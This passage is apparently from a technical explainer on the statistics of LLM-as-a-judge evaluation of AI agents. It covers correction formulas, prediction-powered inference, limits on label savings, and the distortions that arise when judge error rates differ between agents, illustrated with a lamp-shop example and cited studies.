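The correction formula has an advantage when the calibration set and the agent's runs have different shares of good items. On a calibration set of 50 good and 50 bad items, the lamp shop's judge passes 60, which is 10 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 10 points from the judge's 66% pass rate and report 56%. The correction formula still gives 60%, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the share of good items. Lee and colleagues chose it for this reason. A team that adds known failures to its calibration set should keep them out of the sample it uses for prediction-powered inference.

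Other work extends both approaches. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimation and lets them differ between groups of outputs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that there is a ceiling on these savings. With unlimited judged runs, the judge makes each human label worth at most

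1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. No unbiased method that uses random samples and pass or fail verdicts can do better, and tuned prediction-powered inference reaches this ceiling.

They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the agent succeeds. In that case, a judge can at best halve the number of labels a team needs. Applying the formula to two judges shows how the saving changes as agents improve:

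| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Agent's true pass rate | Judge's agreement with true labels | 100 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60% | 82% | 163 |
| 90% and 70% | 90% | 88% | 132 |
| 95% and 95% | 60% | 95% | 509 |
| 95% and 95% | 96% | 95% | 165 |

The limit of two applies to the second and fourth rows. The better judge is very useful for a mediocre agent but much less useful for one that fails only 4% of the time, because a large share of the runs the judge marks as failures are then good runs it misjudged.

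Dorner and colleagues found similar results on two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench. With pass or fail verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models they tested are now old, but the limit is a theorem, so it also applies to current judges.

A team can exceed the twofold limit on label savings if judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises to fourfold. At the lamp shop, checking whether an explanation matches the returns policy may well be easier than handling the whole conversation. A judge that gives a probability instead of a pass or fail verdict can also save more labels. When Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU, the savings increased but stayed below twofold for the strongest models.

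### When error rates differ between agents

Reusing a calibration set works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new agent as on the calibration items. Suppose the lamp shop's new agent writes more convincing explanations, so the judge catches only 50% of its bad runs instead of 70%. Its true pass rate is also lower, at 55% instead of 60%. The judge passes 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 72% of its runs, and the correction with the old error rates gives (0.72 − 0.30)/0.60 = 70%. The shop would report a 10-point gain even though the true pass rate fell by 5 points. The raw scores are also misleading, but they rise less, from 66% to 72%.

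Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the general formula for this error:

bias = [ θ × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (old specificity − new specificity) ] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

Here it is 0.45 × 0.20/0.60, or 15 points. Since J is in the denominator, the same change in error rates causes a larger error in the corrected pass rate when the original judge was weak.

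Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case, though with models answering exam questions instead of agents. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores:

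| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Judge's specificity | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Accuracy after correction with Qwen's rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gemma was 5 points better, but the correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The interval excludes the true difference because it allows for chance variation in the error rates measured on Qwen, but not for Gemma having different error rates. When error rates were measured separately for Gemma, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, three times its true lead.

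Biology was the worst of the four subjects that Fiedler reports, and the judge was hardly better than guessing on Gemma's biology answers. But the correction was also misleading in mathematics, where the judge was better and its J did not differ significantly between the models. The models' true accuracies in mathematics were almost equal, but Gemma's corrected score was 9 points lower than the other model's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

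Some evidence suggests that judges' error rates also differ between real agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 90 combinations of a judge and a pair of agents. Differences in error rates significantly distorted the comparison in only ten of them. The judges' estimates of the gap between two agents were off by 4.3 points on average and 13.1 at worst. The average error is almost as large as the 5-point gain in the lamp shop example.

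Run length may be one cause. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which the sensitivity of three judges was 84–88% on the shortest third of runs but only 18–48% on the longest. An agent that takes more steps could therefore score worse even if it succeeds just as often. The analysis does not show that length itself causes the drop, because long runs may also involve harder tasks. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict could lower sensitivity further. If a judge passes a good long run only 18% of the time, a majority of three independent verdicts passes it 9% of the time.

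### Labelling the new agent's runs

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval before sharing a calibration set. An interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe, as the mathematics result shows.

This check requires much of the labeling that reuse was meant to avoid. In the lamp shop example, if the shop labeled 100 random runs from the new agent, about 45 would be bad. Comparing the judge's specificity on those with its specificity on the original 50 bad items would have only about an even chance of detecting the fall from 70% to 50%. The shop could instead use the same 100 labels for prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need the assumption.

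Ameur and colleagues also recommend having people grade a random sample of each agent's runs. In their simulation of four agents whose runs differed, correcting every agent's pass rate with the same judge error rates gave results that were wrong by up to 25 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Methods that used random human checks had an average bias below 0.3 points. The researchers deliberately built differences in the judge's accuracy into the simulation, so it shows how badly the correction can fail but not how often it fails in practice.

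They also tried measuring error rates separately for 48 types of run, defined by length, kind of task and number of tool calls. Even with 4,800 calibration labels, the average error was 7.7 points, partly because some types still had too few labels. Having people check a random 12% of the new agent's runs reduced it to about 2 points. People can check a larger share of the runs where the judge is least reliable, as long as each run has a known chance of selection and the calculation weights it accordingly.

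*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) suggests starting with a simple method, in which runs are grouped by the judge's scores and people grade a sample from each group. For example, the shop could have people grade one sample of the runs the judge passed and another of the runs it failed. The paper suggests adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

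The team should also decide in advance how many runs to label. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, a team recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 54% of 200 attempts. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of attempts, but they were wider. A team that uses ordinary intervals and stops as soon as the result looks decisive will therefore often be wrong.
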